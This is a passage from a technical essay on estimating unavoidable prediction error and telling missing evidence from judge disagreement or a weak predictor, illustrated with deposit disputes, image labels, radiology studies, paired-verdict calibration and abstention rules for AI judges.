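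Ishida and colleagues can eliminate the bias if somebody knows which verdict is more likely in each case. The estimate is then the share of verdicts that differ from the more likely one, and one verdict per case is enough. But anyone who knew the more likely verdict in every case would already have the best possible predictor. One can also train a model and put its probabilities into the formula. In most of their simulations this gave estimates that were too low, because neural networks trained on single labels tend to be overconfident.

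All these guarantees cover yes-or-no verdicts. Ushio and colleagues leave longer lists of verdicts, such as PolitiFact's six ratings, to future work.

### Why calibrated labels can mislead

Chances taken from one expert's stated confidence or from a language model are sometimes too close to 50% or too far from it. We can calibrate them against recorded verdicts before averaging, but Ushio and colleagues show that even perfect calibration does not ensure an accurate estimate of the Bayes error. In their example, half the cases receive each verdict and a predictor could tell the two halves apart without error, so the Bayes error is 0. Giving every case a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but it produces an estimate of 0.5.

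The same thing can happen with the 1,000 deposit disputes. Panels uphold 34% of them, so a label of 34% on every complaint is calibrated and gives an estimate of 0.34. The true Bayes error for a predictor that uses the complaints is 0.4 × 0.42 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.228. An estimate from calibrated labels is never too low, because it is in effect the Bayes error for a predictor that uses only the label, and having less information never lowers the Bayes error.

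Ushio and colleagues recommend isotonic calibration, which relies on the order of the labels and ignores their size. It needs one real verdict per case:

1. Sort the cases from the lowest label to the highest.
2. Replace the labels with numbers that never decrease along this order and that have the smallest possible squared error against the verdicts.
3. Average the minority shares of the new numbers.

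Suppose a housing adviser gives a 40% chance to complaints that mention a signed inventory, 60% to those that don't mention one, and 70% to those that say none exists. The true chances are 10%, 58% and 90%. Averaging the adviser's minority shares puts the unavoidable error at 0.394, which is far too high. But the adviser ranks the three groups correctly, so isotonic calibration can replace the estimates with the observed rates and give the correct value of 0.228, apart from sampling error.

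If the adviser had ranked the silent complaints below those that mention an inventory, the true rates in that order would be 58%, 10% and 90%. The method's estimated rates cannot decrease along the ranking, so it would merge the first two groups at 30% and return 0.29. The guarantee also fails when labels group cases with different chances, as a constant 50% does.

When the labels are correctly ordered, the upper limit on the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of cases, so making that limit ten times smaller takes a thousand times as many cases. Random noise in the labels adds error roughly in proportion to the amount of noise. Ushio and colleagues also tested ten calibration methods on six real datasets by adding known amounts of label noise and checking whether the estimates rose as they should. Isotonic calibration was among the best three methods on five of the datasets. Platt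 scaling, an older method that fits an S-shaped curve and has no comparable guarantee here, was among the best three on all six.

### What the repeat judges saw

Suppose a deposit scheme sends each of 100 disputes with the same complaint to ten panels, and every panel reads the complete file. The 1,000 verdicts give two very different estimates of the unavoidable error. Averaging the minority share within each dispute gives about 0.10, while taking the minority share of all the verdicts pooled together gives about 0.42.

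Both figures are correct, but 0.10 is the Bayes error for a predictor that reads the full file, and 0.42 is the Bayes error for one that reads only the complaint. The ten panels in one dispute either all find the same inventory or all find that none exists, so their votes cannot show how the verdict would have changed if that fact had been different. If the developers of a complaint-only predictor took 0.10 as their target, they would think that a perfect predictor still had 32 percentage points of avoidable error, and might spend years trying to improve it. Adding panels to each dispute would not correct the target, because it would only make the estimate of 0.10 more precise.

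So anyone needs to know what the repeat judges saw before using such an estimate. If they saw evidence that the predictor lacks, the verdicts have to come from different cases that look alike in the predictor's input, with one verdict per case being enough.

Real complaints are never identical, so someone has to decide which ones count as alike. Very broad groups make the estimate too high. Treating all 1,000 complaints as alike, for example, gives 0.34 instead of 0.228. Very small groups make it too low. Groups of three silent complaints would give 0.244 instead of 0.42, the same shortfall as for three verdicts on the stain. Isotonic calibration avoids the need to choose groups by ranking the cases by a predictor's forecasts, but the result is only as good as the ranking. A simpler check is to compare the estimate with the predictor's own error rate on new cases, which is an upper limit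 on the Bayes error, apart from sampling error.

Researchers have applied these methods to peer review, a real slow judgment. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviewers' scores and its decisions. Ishida and colleagues turned each paper's average score into a chance of acceptance, and their estimates of the Bayes error for the years 2017 to 2023 range from 6.8% to 9.6%. Ushio and colleagues repeated the analysis with more years and interpret the Bayes error as the chance that an ideal reviewer would reject a good paper or accept a bad one.

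It seems safer to interpret the figure more narrowly, as mainly showing how well the average score predicts the decision, since the labels come from that score. A model that forecasts acceptance from the paper alone has no scores, and different reviewers might have scored the paper differently, so its Bayes error is probably higher. Sending the same papers to several independent committees would measure that error. Repeating the judgment works here because the predictor has the whole paper and lacks only the reviewers' opinions, which would vary between committees.

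### Pictures that seemed too easy

An estimate of the Bayes error can also be too high, as happened with CIFAR-10H, the relabelled pictures mentioned earlier. Ishida and colleagues split the ten categories into two groups in four different ways, such as animals against artefacts, and estimated the Bayes error from the votes. In all four cases, a Vision Transformer, a type of image classifier, made fewer errors than the estimated minimum.

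Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the model had overfitted to the test pictures. Its error rose slightly on a version of the test without duplicates of the training pictures, and much more on a fresh set of pictures, but it stayed below the estimated minimum both times. A better explanation is that the CIFAR-10H labellers, who saw only the shrunken pictures, were less certain than the original labels imply, which raised the estimate. When Ishida and colleagues scored the model against labels drawn at random from the CIFAR-10H votes, its error matched or slightly exceeded the estimated minimum.

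The model received the same small pictures as the labellers, but it could still beat the estimate because the votes reflect what people can make out in them, and a model trained on the original labels can apparently get more from the same pixels. For a similar reason, asking people to guess verdicts from the complaint alone would not reveal the 0.42. If ten readers all sensibly guess "upheld", the minority share is zero, so their guesses have to be compared with what panels decided. Ushio and colleagues did the equivalent for CIFAR-10H by calibrating the votes against the original labels, which lowered the estimate to a far more reasonable level.

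The same mismatch weakens the bound of 0.00276. Its calculation assumes a Bayes error of at most 0.05%, which is the Vision Transformer's error on the original labels. The CIFAR-10H votes evidently have a higher Bayes error. If it were 1%, the same formula would allow a bias of about 0.014, which is still much smaller than 0.557.

Ishida and colleagues made a sounder comparison with small pictures of clothing, for which they collected new votes on each picture's label. A standard image model was wrong 3.85% of the time against labels drawn from those votes, and the estimated minimum error was 3.48%. A better model could therefore remove only about 0.4 percentage points of error.

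### Human agreement as a ceiling

Many studies compare a model's accuracy with how often people agree with each other, but the highest accuracy a model could reach can be above that rate. In the inventory dispute, two panels that read the same file agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, but a predictor given that file can be right 90% of the time.

The rate at which two judges agree limits how accurate any predictor can be. If the majority verdict leads by *d* in some case (0.8 for a 90–10 split), two random judges agree with probability (1 + *d*²)/2, and the best predictor is right with probability (1 + *d*)/2. Averaged over many cases, if the agreement rate is *A*, the best possible accuracy is between *A* and (1 + √(2*A* − 1))/2. It equals *A* if every case is either unanimous or evenly split, and reaches the upper value if *d* is the same in every case. For an agreement rate of 77%, the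 range is 77% to 87%.

TASTE tests how often models match experts' preferences between safety research proposals. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time. The correct answer for each pair is the preference of one researcher, who reported strong confidence after discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. To estimate the human figure, Baig and colleagues compared these answers with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. For most pairs, they drew the two proposals' scores independently, often from different people, because in many cases nobody else had scored both. Agreement was 77% on the 85 pairs without ties, and ranged from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs they kept. When they counted only researchers who had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but on only 50 pairs.

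Selecting clear cases also matters. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time on proposals written for the same question. The formula above puts the best possible accuracy on those judgments between 53% and 62%. The formula is only a rough guide for the final benchmark, because the benchmark's answers come from unusually confident researchers, not random ones.

A model can fall short of human agreement because it lacks evidence the humans had. The best possible forecast of deposit verdicts from the complaint alone is right 58% of the time, while panels with the full file agree with each other 82% of the time. In TASTE, however, the models had the same proposals and scoring guide as the researchers, and several findings point to weaker judgment. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it did more reasoning on the same input. Swapping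 the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Missing evidence can't explain why removing the question from the input raised the models' accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs written for the same question. The models had been giving too much weight to how well each proposal answered that question.

Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 was right on 69% of the other 74 pairs, so those 18 seem to account for much of its shortfall.

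Missing evidence may still explain part of the gap. The researchers could learn from each other in discussion, and in 9% of their disagreements one of them did not know about relevant earlier work. Another 44% came from different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, or from different priorities. One researcher supplied about 40% of the correct answers, so a predictor given this person's views might do considerably better. Showing the models examples of researchers' earlier preferences helped some models but not others. One could test for missing evidence directly by giving the models transcripts of the discussions and checking whether their accuracy rises.

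The human verdicts were also fairly quick, with about ten minutes scheduled per proposal, including discussion. One commenter on the LessWrong post by Baig and colleagues doubted that this was enough time to form a considered opinion. The commenter had the same doubt about the models, which wrote out little reasoning and apparently could not search the web.

Every other model that Baig and colleagues tested scored close enough to 50% that guessing could explain the result, and the lowest score was about 41%. Missing evidence would lower a well-calibrated predictor's accuracy towards chance but not below it. A score below chance therefore suggests either a bias against what the experts value or bad luck, which is quite possible with only 92 pairs.

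These scores do not show that AI models lack research judgment in general. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design a series of experiments and draw conclusions from the results, on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the best human expert's score with less than half as much computing time for experiments, although the uncertainty range runs from a small advantage to a more than fourfold one. The models could run another experiment when they lacked a fact, and their scores depended on measured results, so they did not have to predict anyone's opinion.

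## Telling missing evidence from disagreement among judges and from a weak predictor

A forecast of 58% can have three causes. The complaint may leave out the signed inventory, as in the original dispute. Panels may disagree about a stain even though they and the predictor have the same evidence. Or the predictor may be weak. Suppose 600 of 1,000 complaints state that there was no inventory and 400 mention a signed one, but the predictor overlooks those sentences and forecasts 58% for every complaint.

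Panels uphold about 580 of 1,000 complaints in each situation, so the forecast is calibrated and has the same Brier score in all three. But the remedies differ. If evidence is missing, the remedy is to ask about the inventory; if judges disagree, it is to write clearer rules about normal wear; and if the predictor is weak, it is to improve the predictor.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with X-rays. A model gives a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. The scans with that forecast may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't. With one doctor's label per scan, the labels split evenly in both cases. A second doctor's independent opinion on each scan distinguishes the two cases, because the doctors would disagree about half of the ambiguous scans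 and none of the clear ones.

### Two verdicts on the same case

The same idea works for deposit disputes. Write π for the chance that a panel upholds the complaint once it has read the full file, so π is 0.9 without an inventory and 0.1 with one. If two panels read the same file independently, the chance that both uphold the complaint is π². Averaged over the possible files, their verdicts *V*<sub>1</sub> and *V*<sub>2</sub> have the covariance

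Cov(*V*<sub>1</sub>, *V*<sub>2</sub> | *x*) = E[π² | *x*] − (E[π | *x*])² = Var(π | *x*)

The right-hand side is the part of the variance that comes from facts the panels know and the predictor doesn't. In the inventory dispute, both panels uphold the complaint with probability 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.49. Subtracting 0.58² gives 0.1536, the figure we calculated earlier from the known probabilities. This calculation needs only the verdicts, so it would work even if nobody knew that the missing fact was an inventory.

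| Cause of the 58% forecast | Both uphold | Panels split | Both reject | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing inventory | 49% | 18% | 33% | 0.1536 |
| Disagreement about a stain | 33.6% | 48.7% | 17.6% | 0 |
| Overlooked sentences | 49% | 18% | 33% | 0.1536 |

The variance due to judge disagreement, which is half the rate of split verdicts, is 0.09 in the first and third rows and 0.2436 in the second.

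The test needs fairly few verdicts when the causes differ this much. With the usual safeguards, about 18 pairs of verdicts would distinguish a split rate of 18% from one of 49%. At Ought's estimate of five hours per verdict, that is 180 hours of work. Measuring the covariance itself to within about 0.02 would take 100 pairs.

The panels must work independently. If they confer, their agreement will seem to come from evidence that the predictor lacks. The same happens if both copies of a file go to the same office and some offices are more lenient than others. Assigning panels at random avoids this second problem.

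The test also assumes that both panels find the same evidence. Suppose each panel finds an existing inventory only half the time, and otherwise rules as if there were none. The chance of "upheld" is then 0.9 without an inventory and 0.5 with one, and the covariance falls to 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4² = 0.0384. Most of the inventory's effect now counts as disagreement, because two panels with the same dispute may have seen different evidence. This problem arises in fact-checking, where each researcher looks for evidence separately. Giving both judges a file compiled by a third person would fix it, but their verdicts would then no longer reflect their own research.

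More verdicts per case reveal more about the hidden facts. According to Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, one can estimate the averages of π, π² and so on up to π<sup>*k*</sup> from *k* verdicts per case. Two verdicts are enough to split the variance, but splitting the entropy generally takes more. If we knew that a single yes-or-no fact was missing, three verdicts per dispute would in principle be enough to recover all the numbers in the example: the 60% chance of no inventory, and the 90% and 10% chances of success.

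### Training a model to predict pairs

Calculating a covariance requires many cases that look alike to the predictor. Johnson and colleagues instead train a model to estimate it for each case. Every training case has two independent answers. The model predicts the first, then receives the actual first answer and predicts the second. Training applies the usual logarithmic penalty to both predictions.

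Seeing one answer to a case doesn't help a model predict a second if the model already gives each possible answer its true probability, because the two answers are independent once the case is fixed. But when the model lacks something it needs to get those probabilities right, the first answer can improve its prediction of the second. Johnson and colleagues call this "cheating", like looking at a neighbour's exam paper, and use the amount of it to measure what the model lacks.

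In the inventory dispute, a good model forecasts 58% for the second panel before it sees the first panel's verdict. If the first panel upheld the complaint, there is probably no inventory, and the forecast rises to 0.49/0.58, or 84%. If the first panel rejected it, the forecast falls to 21%. In the stain dispute the forecast stays at 58% either way. The variance of the hidden chances is

*q*(1) × (*q*(1 | 1) − *q*(1))

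where *q*(1) is the forecast for "upheld" and *q*(1 | 1) is the forecast after seeing another panel uphold the complaint. Here it is 0.58 × (0.845 − 0.58), which is again 0.1536. Only training requires paired verdicts. With a new complaint, one can tell the model that an imaginary first panel upheld it and see how far the forecast moves.

A model is second-order calibrated if both its forecast and its stated variance are right on average. For example, among all the cases for which it reports a chance of 58% and a variance of 0.1536, the true chances given the full file must have a mean of 0.58 and a variance of 0.1536. Ordinary calibration requires only the mean to be right.

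Johnson and colleagues prove that this condition is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of answers, so anyone with paired data can check it even though nobody observes the true chances. For yes-or-no verdicts, the equivalence holds because the mean and variance of the true chance of upholding can be converted to pair probabilities and back. If the mean is *m* and the variance is *v*, both panels uphold with probability *m*² + *v*, both reject with probability (1 − *m*)² + *v*, and they split the rest of the time.

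If a model is second-order calibrated, its stated variance *v* also limits how many cases can have a true chance far from the forecast. At most 5% of the cases with a given report have a true chance more than √(*v*/0.05) from the forecast. For a variance of 0.0005, that distance is 10 percentage points. For the inventory dispute it is 1.75, which sets no limit because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. This is expected, since every true chance in that example is far from 58%.

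Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, the pictures with about 50 labels each. They compared each model's estimated variance with the actual squared distance between its forecasts and the annotators' answers, summed over the possible labels. For their best model, the estimate was 0.054 and the actual figure was 0.052. When they made the task harder by scrambling the centre of each picture and adding extra classes, the estimate rose to 0.153 and the actual figure to 0.150.

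A common alternative is to train several networks and treat their disagreement as a measure of ignorance. With eight networks, that measure was 0.014 on both versions of the task, although the actual error rose from 0.053 to 0.148. The networks had similar weaknesses, so their predictions agreed even when they were wrong. Agreement between predictors is therefore poor evidence that no evidence is missing from the input.

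In another experiment, a small language model learned to make true statements about the digits of π. It had seen early digits often and later ones rarely. Showing the model the answer more than tripled the probability of "That's the number six" for a digit it hadn't learned, but barely changed the probability of the answer for one it had learned. Discarding the statements whose probability changed most removed false statements at least as well as the other filters tested.

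Real models will not be perfectly calibrated on pairs, but paired verdicts can also be used to correct them afterwards. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, add a little random noise to a model's predicted mean and variance, then fit two smooth functions of these numbers. One estimates how often the first judge says yes, and the other how often both do. Subtracting the square of the first from the second gives a corrected variance. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many pairs, and Ciosek and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in this setting.

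A cruder version of the same idea needs no paired training data. In their work on unfinished sentences about a Swedish lake, Ahdritz and colleagues gave a language model a text followed by one of the model's own guesses at the next word, then repeated the text. They expected a model to copy the guess more readily if it lacked the relevant knowledge than if many continuations were possible. The test predicted better than chance whether a larger model would be confident.

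### What pairs leave mixed together

The first and third rows of the table of panel verdicts are identical. Two panels agree more often than the forecast implies whenever they know something that the predictor doesn't use, whether the input lacks it or the predictor overlooked it. Among cases with the same forecast *q*, the covariance has two parts:

Cov(*V*<sub>1</sub>, *V*<sub>2</sub> | *q*) = E[Var(π | *x*) | *q*] + Var(E[π | *x*] | *q*)

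The first part comes from missing evidence. The second is the grouping loss, which a better reading of the same input could remove.

The crude predictor described earlier, which checks only for the word "inventory", ignores useful evidence in some complaints and lacks the deciding evidence in others. It forecasts 18% for the 600 complaints that contain the word, of which 540 mention a signed inventory and 60 say that none exists. Pairs of verdicts on these complaints have a covariance of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.0576, all of it because the predictor doesn't distinguish the two cases. For the 400 complaints without the word, the covariance is 0.1536, all of it due to missing evidence. A better model would help only with the first group, but someone with only the forecasts and the paired verdicts might conclude that the second group needs one more urgently, because its covariance is larger.

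An experiment by Johnson and colleagues with a simulated frozen lake shows the same ambiguity. Experts cross the lake while avoiding an unsafe patch. They always know where the patch is, but the model trained to imitate them has its position in the input only half the time. When the position was missing, the pair method rejected routes across the lake and kept those around it. This is the right response to missing evidence, and the model didn't need a list of hidden facts. But the same routes would be rejected if the input included the patch's position and the model had failed to learn that the patch was unsafe.

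The difference may not matter to someone deciding now whether to trust a forecast, but it matters to whoever has to improve the predictor. Ciosek and colleagues describe the variance that pairs measure as "resolvable ignorance", which is misleading for slow judgments unless one adds what would resolve it.

### Giving people the predictor's input

To separate missing evidence from a weak predictor, one can ask skilled people to forecast the panel's verdict from the complaint alone. One can also add the suspected fact to the predictor's input and measure how much its predictions improve.

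| Check | Missing inventory | Disagreement about a stain | Overlooked sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two panels with the full file disagree | 18% | 49% | 18% |
| Careful readers of the complaint alone forecast correctly | 58% | 58% | 90% |
| Predictor is right once told whether an inventory exists | 90% | 58% | 90% |

Giving the predictor the inventory fact as a plain yes or no also raises its accuracy in the third situation, because it failed to extract that fact from the text. So an improvement doesn't prove that the fact was missing from the input. If readers do much better than the predictor, the predictor is weak. If they do no better, the comparison doesn't settle the cause, because the evidence may be missing or the readers may be bad at reading complaints.

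*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) analyses a case where people saw something that the algorithms missed. Eight leading algorithms and three radiologists examined 500 chest X-rays for signs of a collapsed lung. The correct answer was the majority vote of five other radiologists. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms reported a collapse in the same 148 patients (29.6% of the total), and some of those patients did not have one. The three radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of the patients in this group without a collapse, but missed 16%, 27% and 7% of the real collapses.

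The radiologists had only the X-ray, so their extra information must have come from the image, and missing it was a weakness of the algorithms. However, the comparison used yes-or-no answers, and the probabilities behind them might have separated some of the same patients.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, varied the evidence given to 227 professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. There were four conditions: the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with an AI system's predictions, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's reason for the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results. Some of the radiologists read the same patients' X-rays in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings to make them less likely to remember the cases.

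The clinical history brought the radiologists' assessments closer to those of a group of five specialists. The AI system had not received the history, so this is good evidence that its input lacked something relevant. The AI's predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but they did not improve the radiologists' average performance. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. In any test that reveals a fact, a judge or predictor may likewise fail to improve because it uses the fact badly.

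A good enough model may also be able to recover some of the history from the picture. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) shows that summaries of earlier hospital stays are often enough to predict the labels of a later X-ray without the picture. It also cites work in which image models recovered patients' demographic details and the type of scanner from X-rays. To measure what the text adds for a predictor, one should therefore compare a model given both text and picture with an equally strong model given only the picture.

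Restricted readers should forecast the panel's verdict rather than give their own. People who lack context tend to guess at it, and their guesses differ. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which covers ratings of toxic online comments, gives the example of a rater who assumes that a comment is a reply to another toxic comment and so judges it more leniently. It also cites a study in which showing raters more background changed their judgments of most comments. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) reports a similar problem with passages from novels, where annotators saw only a sentence or two on either side and had to guess how the characters were related. If restricted readers give their own verdicts, some of the spread among them comes from missing evidence, so not all of it should be counted as disagreement among judges.

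### Matching cases on the input

The swap test that Alur and colleagues applied to emergency doctors is another way to separate the causes. It compares patients with the same input, so even a better predictor could not tell them apart. If the patients shared only a forecast, their inputs might still differ in ways that a better predictor could use.

If the doctors had no private information, swapping decisions between matched patients would make no systematic difference. To test this, the researchers swap each pair's decisions with probability one half, count the doctors' errors in the reshuffled data, and repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value, the chance of seeing such good decisions by luck, is the share of reshuffled datasets in which the doctors make no more errors than they actually did.

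The p-value was below 0.001 with 1,000 matched pairs, 0.003 with 250, and 0.061 with 100. It was highest with 100 pairs because only six swaps changed the number of errors. Most swaps don't change that number, because the two patients must have had both different decisions and different outcomes.

For slow judgments, the test can use the verdicts of two panels on each dispute. It pairs disputes with identical complaints and swaps the first panels' verdicts within each pair. Out of 1,000 pairs in the inventory dispute, about 323 swaps would reduce the agreement between panels and 16 would increase it. In the stain dispute, about 119 would do each. For the overlooked sentences, matching would pair complaints that mention an inventory with others that mention one, so the imbalance between reductions and increases would disappear, which distinguishes a weak predictor from missing evidence.

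Matches are hard to find. Even among the emergency patients, the researchers had to accept 265 inexact matches to use all 1,808 possible pairs. Alur and colleagues say their test doesn't scale well to inputs with many features. One can match complaints on a model's summary of the text, but any detail the summary drops will then look like missing evidence. One also can't tell from a positive result which fact is missing or how much it would improve the forecast.

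### Separating ignorance from disagreement with ordinary labels

Sometimes every judge has the predictor's input, so a spread-out forecast can come only from disagreement among the judges or from too little information about their views. Ryan Lail of Composo AI studies how to tell these apart in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*. A language model predicts how a group of experts would split on an item, and the user must decide which items to send to the experts. More labels provide information about the experts' views without reducing their disagreement.

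Lail counts the language model's prediction as a certain number of expert labels, then adds the real ones. Suppose the model predicts a 58–42 split between "upheld" and "rejected", and its prediction counts as five labels. That gives 2.9 votes for "upheld" and 2.1 for "rejected". If three experts all say "upheld", the new estimate is 5.9 votes out of 8, or 74%. The total matters too, because an estimate of 74% based on 80 votes would leave much less to learn. A regression on the existing labels determines how many labels the model's predictions count as.

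The first experiment used 500 three-sided dice whose true biases Lail knew. Each die's true randomness stood in for disagreement among judges. GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model, read a description of each die and predicted the results of 100 rolls. The descriptions ranged from uninformative to very detailed, and the method also received up to ten real rolls per die. The method's estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and 0.08 with the true randomness. Its estimate of disagreement had a correlation of 0.45 with the true randomness and −0.12 with the error.

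The language model's stated confidence was no guide to its error. Its confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information about the bias, and below 1 when the die was described only as weighted. The error was nearly the same in both cases, 0.53 and 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 2. With the most detailed descriptions, the error fell to 0.007, but confidence was only 15. Across all the dice, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors.

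The second experiment used ChaosNLI, a collection of 3,113 sentence pairs for which 100 people had judged whether one sentence implies the other. Each pair began with 0 to 10 known labels. Lail then used several rules to choose a tenth of the pairs to receive more labels, and measured how much total error those labels removed.

| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Greatest estimated ignorance | 15.0 |
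| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Greatest total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain predictions was no better than choosing at random, because people disagree about many of those pairs. The model's stated confidence did no better. It averaged about 90 out of 100, although the model's predictions were about three times as far from the human answers as sampling noise would explain.

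The ignorance ranking beat counting labels by only 0.7, which could easily be due to chance. The regression had given the model's predictions a weight of about five votes on nearly every item, so the ranking mostly followed the number of existing labels. Lail had also not planned to test the version that produced the 15.0. The planned version, which ranked pairs by the expected benefit of one more label, removed 12.7, and its lead over total uncertainty could be due to chance. The experiment therefore supports sending experts the items with the least evidence, but does not yet support the more elaborate method. Lail suggests testing that method on items that differ in how familiar they are to the model, but says that no public dataset has both this variation and enough labels per item.

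Everyone in ChaosNLI read the same two sentences, so missing evidence played no part. With deposit complaints, the method would count an unknown inventory as ignorance, because each panel's verdict on a dispute also reveals something about that dispute's file. It would correctly flag complaints that don't mention an inventory as worth another look, but asking the landlord, who could answer in a sentence, would take far less effort than a full panel hearing.

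## When to abstain

A deposit scheme could use forecasts to settle most complaints without a hearing and send only the uncertain ones to a panel. Suppose a wrong prediction costs the scheme 100 and a hearing costs 30. For the complaint that doesn't mention an inventory, the best guess is "upheld", which is wrong 42% of the time, so predicting costs 42 on average. Abstaining costs 30, so the scheme should send this complaint to a panel.

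### Chow's rule

Write *e* for the chance that the best guess is wrong, *L* for the cost of an error and *c* for the cost of abstaining. Predicting costs *eL* on average, so abstaining is cheaper when

*eL* > *c*, or equivalently *e* > *c*/*L*

The choice in one case doesn't affect the others, so choosing the cheaper option in each case minimizes the total cost. Here *c*/*L* is 0.3, so the scheme should predict "upheld" when the forecast is above 70%, predict "rejected" when it is below 30%, and abstain in between. If a hearing cost more than 50, the scheme should never abstain, because the better of two guesses is wrong at most half the time.

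This is Chow's rule, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) traces to a 1970 paper by Chow. In the rule's general form, the predictor computes the expected loss for each possible prediction and abstains if even the lowest exceeds the loss from abstaining. This allows some errors to count as worse than others. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) also lets the loss from abstaining vary from case to case. For instance, the loss from holding a hearing might be greater when the tenant urgently needs the money.

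### One forecast, several decisions

The right action depends on the user's costs as well as the forecast. All four users below have the same 58% forecast.

| User | Cost of an error | Cost of handing over | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scheme above | 100 | 30 | Abstain (30, against 42 for "upheld") |
| A scheme with a long queue for hearings | 100 | 50 | Predict "upheld" (42) |
| A website offering rough guidance | 20 | 30 | Predict "upheld" (8.4) |
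| An adviser who fears raising false hopes | 150 for a false "upheld", 50 for a false "rejected" | 30 | Predict "rejected" (29) |

If the first scheme published only its decision to abstain, the others could infer only that the forecast lies between 30% and 70%. The website could not determine which verdict was more likely, and the adviser would not know whether to predict "rejected" or hand the case over. Publishing the forecast instead would provide that information and still let anyone work out when to abstain.

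A system can learn when to abstain without estimating exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if *c*/*L* is 0.2, it is enough to know that the chance of a verdict exceeds 80%, whether it is 88% or 96%. But such a system fits only one value of *c*/*L*, so a user with a different value would need another system.

### Risk and coverage

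When a predictor can abstain, coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Of the 1,000 disputes described earlier, 400 have complaints that don't mention an inventory, and the best guess is wrong in 42% of them. It is wrong in 10% of the other 600, where the complaint specifies whether an inventory exists.

| Complaints answered | Coverage | Selective risk | Average cost per complaint |
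|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 22.8% | 22.8 |
| The 600, plus 111 of the 400 chosen at random | 71% | 15% | 19.3 |
| Only the 600 | 60% | 10% | 18.0 |
| None | 0% | – | 30.0 |

Someone who finds it hard to say how bad an error is can set a target for risk and maximise coverage, or set a target for coverage and minimise risk. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule. The predictor answers every case whose chance of error is below some threshold and abstains on every case above it. If many cases lie exactly on the threshold, it may have to choose among them at random.

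In the table's second row, where the target risk is 15%, the average risk meets the target, but the predictions for 111 of the tenants are wrong 42% of the time. A limit on average risk therefore doesn't limit the risk for each person who gets a prediction.

### Setting the threshold with real data

Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) considers impossible to obtain in practice. An overconfident predictor that gave the silent complaints a 75% chance of success would estimate the expected cost of errors at 25 per case and answer them all, although the true expected cost is 42 per case.

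Developers usually set the confidence threshold for answering by collecting verdicts on cases left out of training. They rank these cases by the predictor's confidence and lower the threshold as long as the error rate among the answered cases stays within the target. But a threshold chosen because it did well on one sample may have done so partly by luck. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tried this method on AI judges that predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. With a target of 10%, two of the four judges had error rates of about 12% on new cases from MT-Bench, a standard test.

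The paper's own method requires a safety margin of one error. For a 10% target, 100 answers in the sample may include at most nine errors, rather than ten. The error rate on new cases then averaged just under 10%. The four judges answered between 25% and 54% of the MT-Bench cases. Had they answered every case, they would have been wrong on 22% to 27%.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses a stricter test. For each threshold, it calculates an upper confidence bound, the highest true error rate reasonably consistent with the errors in the sample. It starts with the strictest threshold and relaxes it as long as the bound does not exceed the target. For a 10% target and 90% confidence, a threshold that yields 100 answers passes with at most five errors, and a threshold with no errors needs at least 22 answers to pass.

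Jung and colleagues' stricter test gives a stronger guarantee, because their threshold meets the target for at least nine out of ten samples a user might collect. Badshah and colleagues guarantee the target only on average over such samples, so a user with an unlucky sample could miss the target. Jung and colleagues mostly used 500 labelled cases to set their thresholds.

### Escalating uncertain cases

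Jung and colleagues' system begins with a cheap AI judge and passes the case to a stronger one if the first isn't confident enough. If the strongest judge isn't confident enough either, the system abstains. To measure confidence, the system shows a judge a few examples of earlier human preferences, asks for its preference, and repeats this with different examples. Confidence is high if the answers agree.

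On a set of real chatbot conversations, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it had to answer every case. With a target of 85% agreement, a system that could abstain answered 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. It used GPT-4 for less than a fifth of its answers.

People also disagreed more about the cases on which the system abstained. On average, 82% of annotators sided with the majority on those cases, compared with 90% on the cases it answered. The annotators and the AI judges had the same text, so this is disagreement among judges. Sending such a case to one more person would add another opinion without settling it, whereas a deposit panel that finds the inventory usually settles the dispute.

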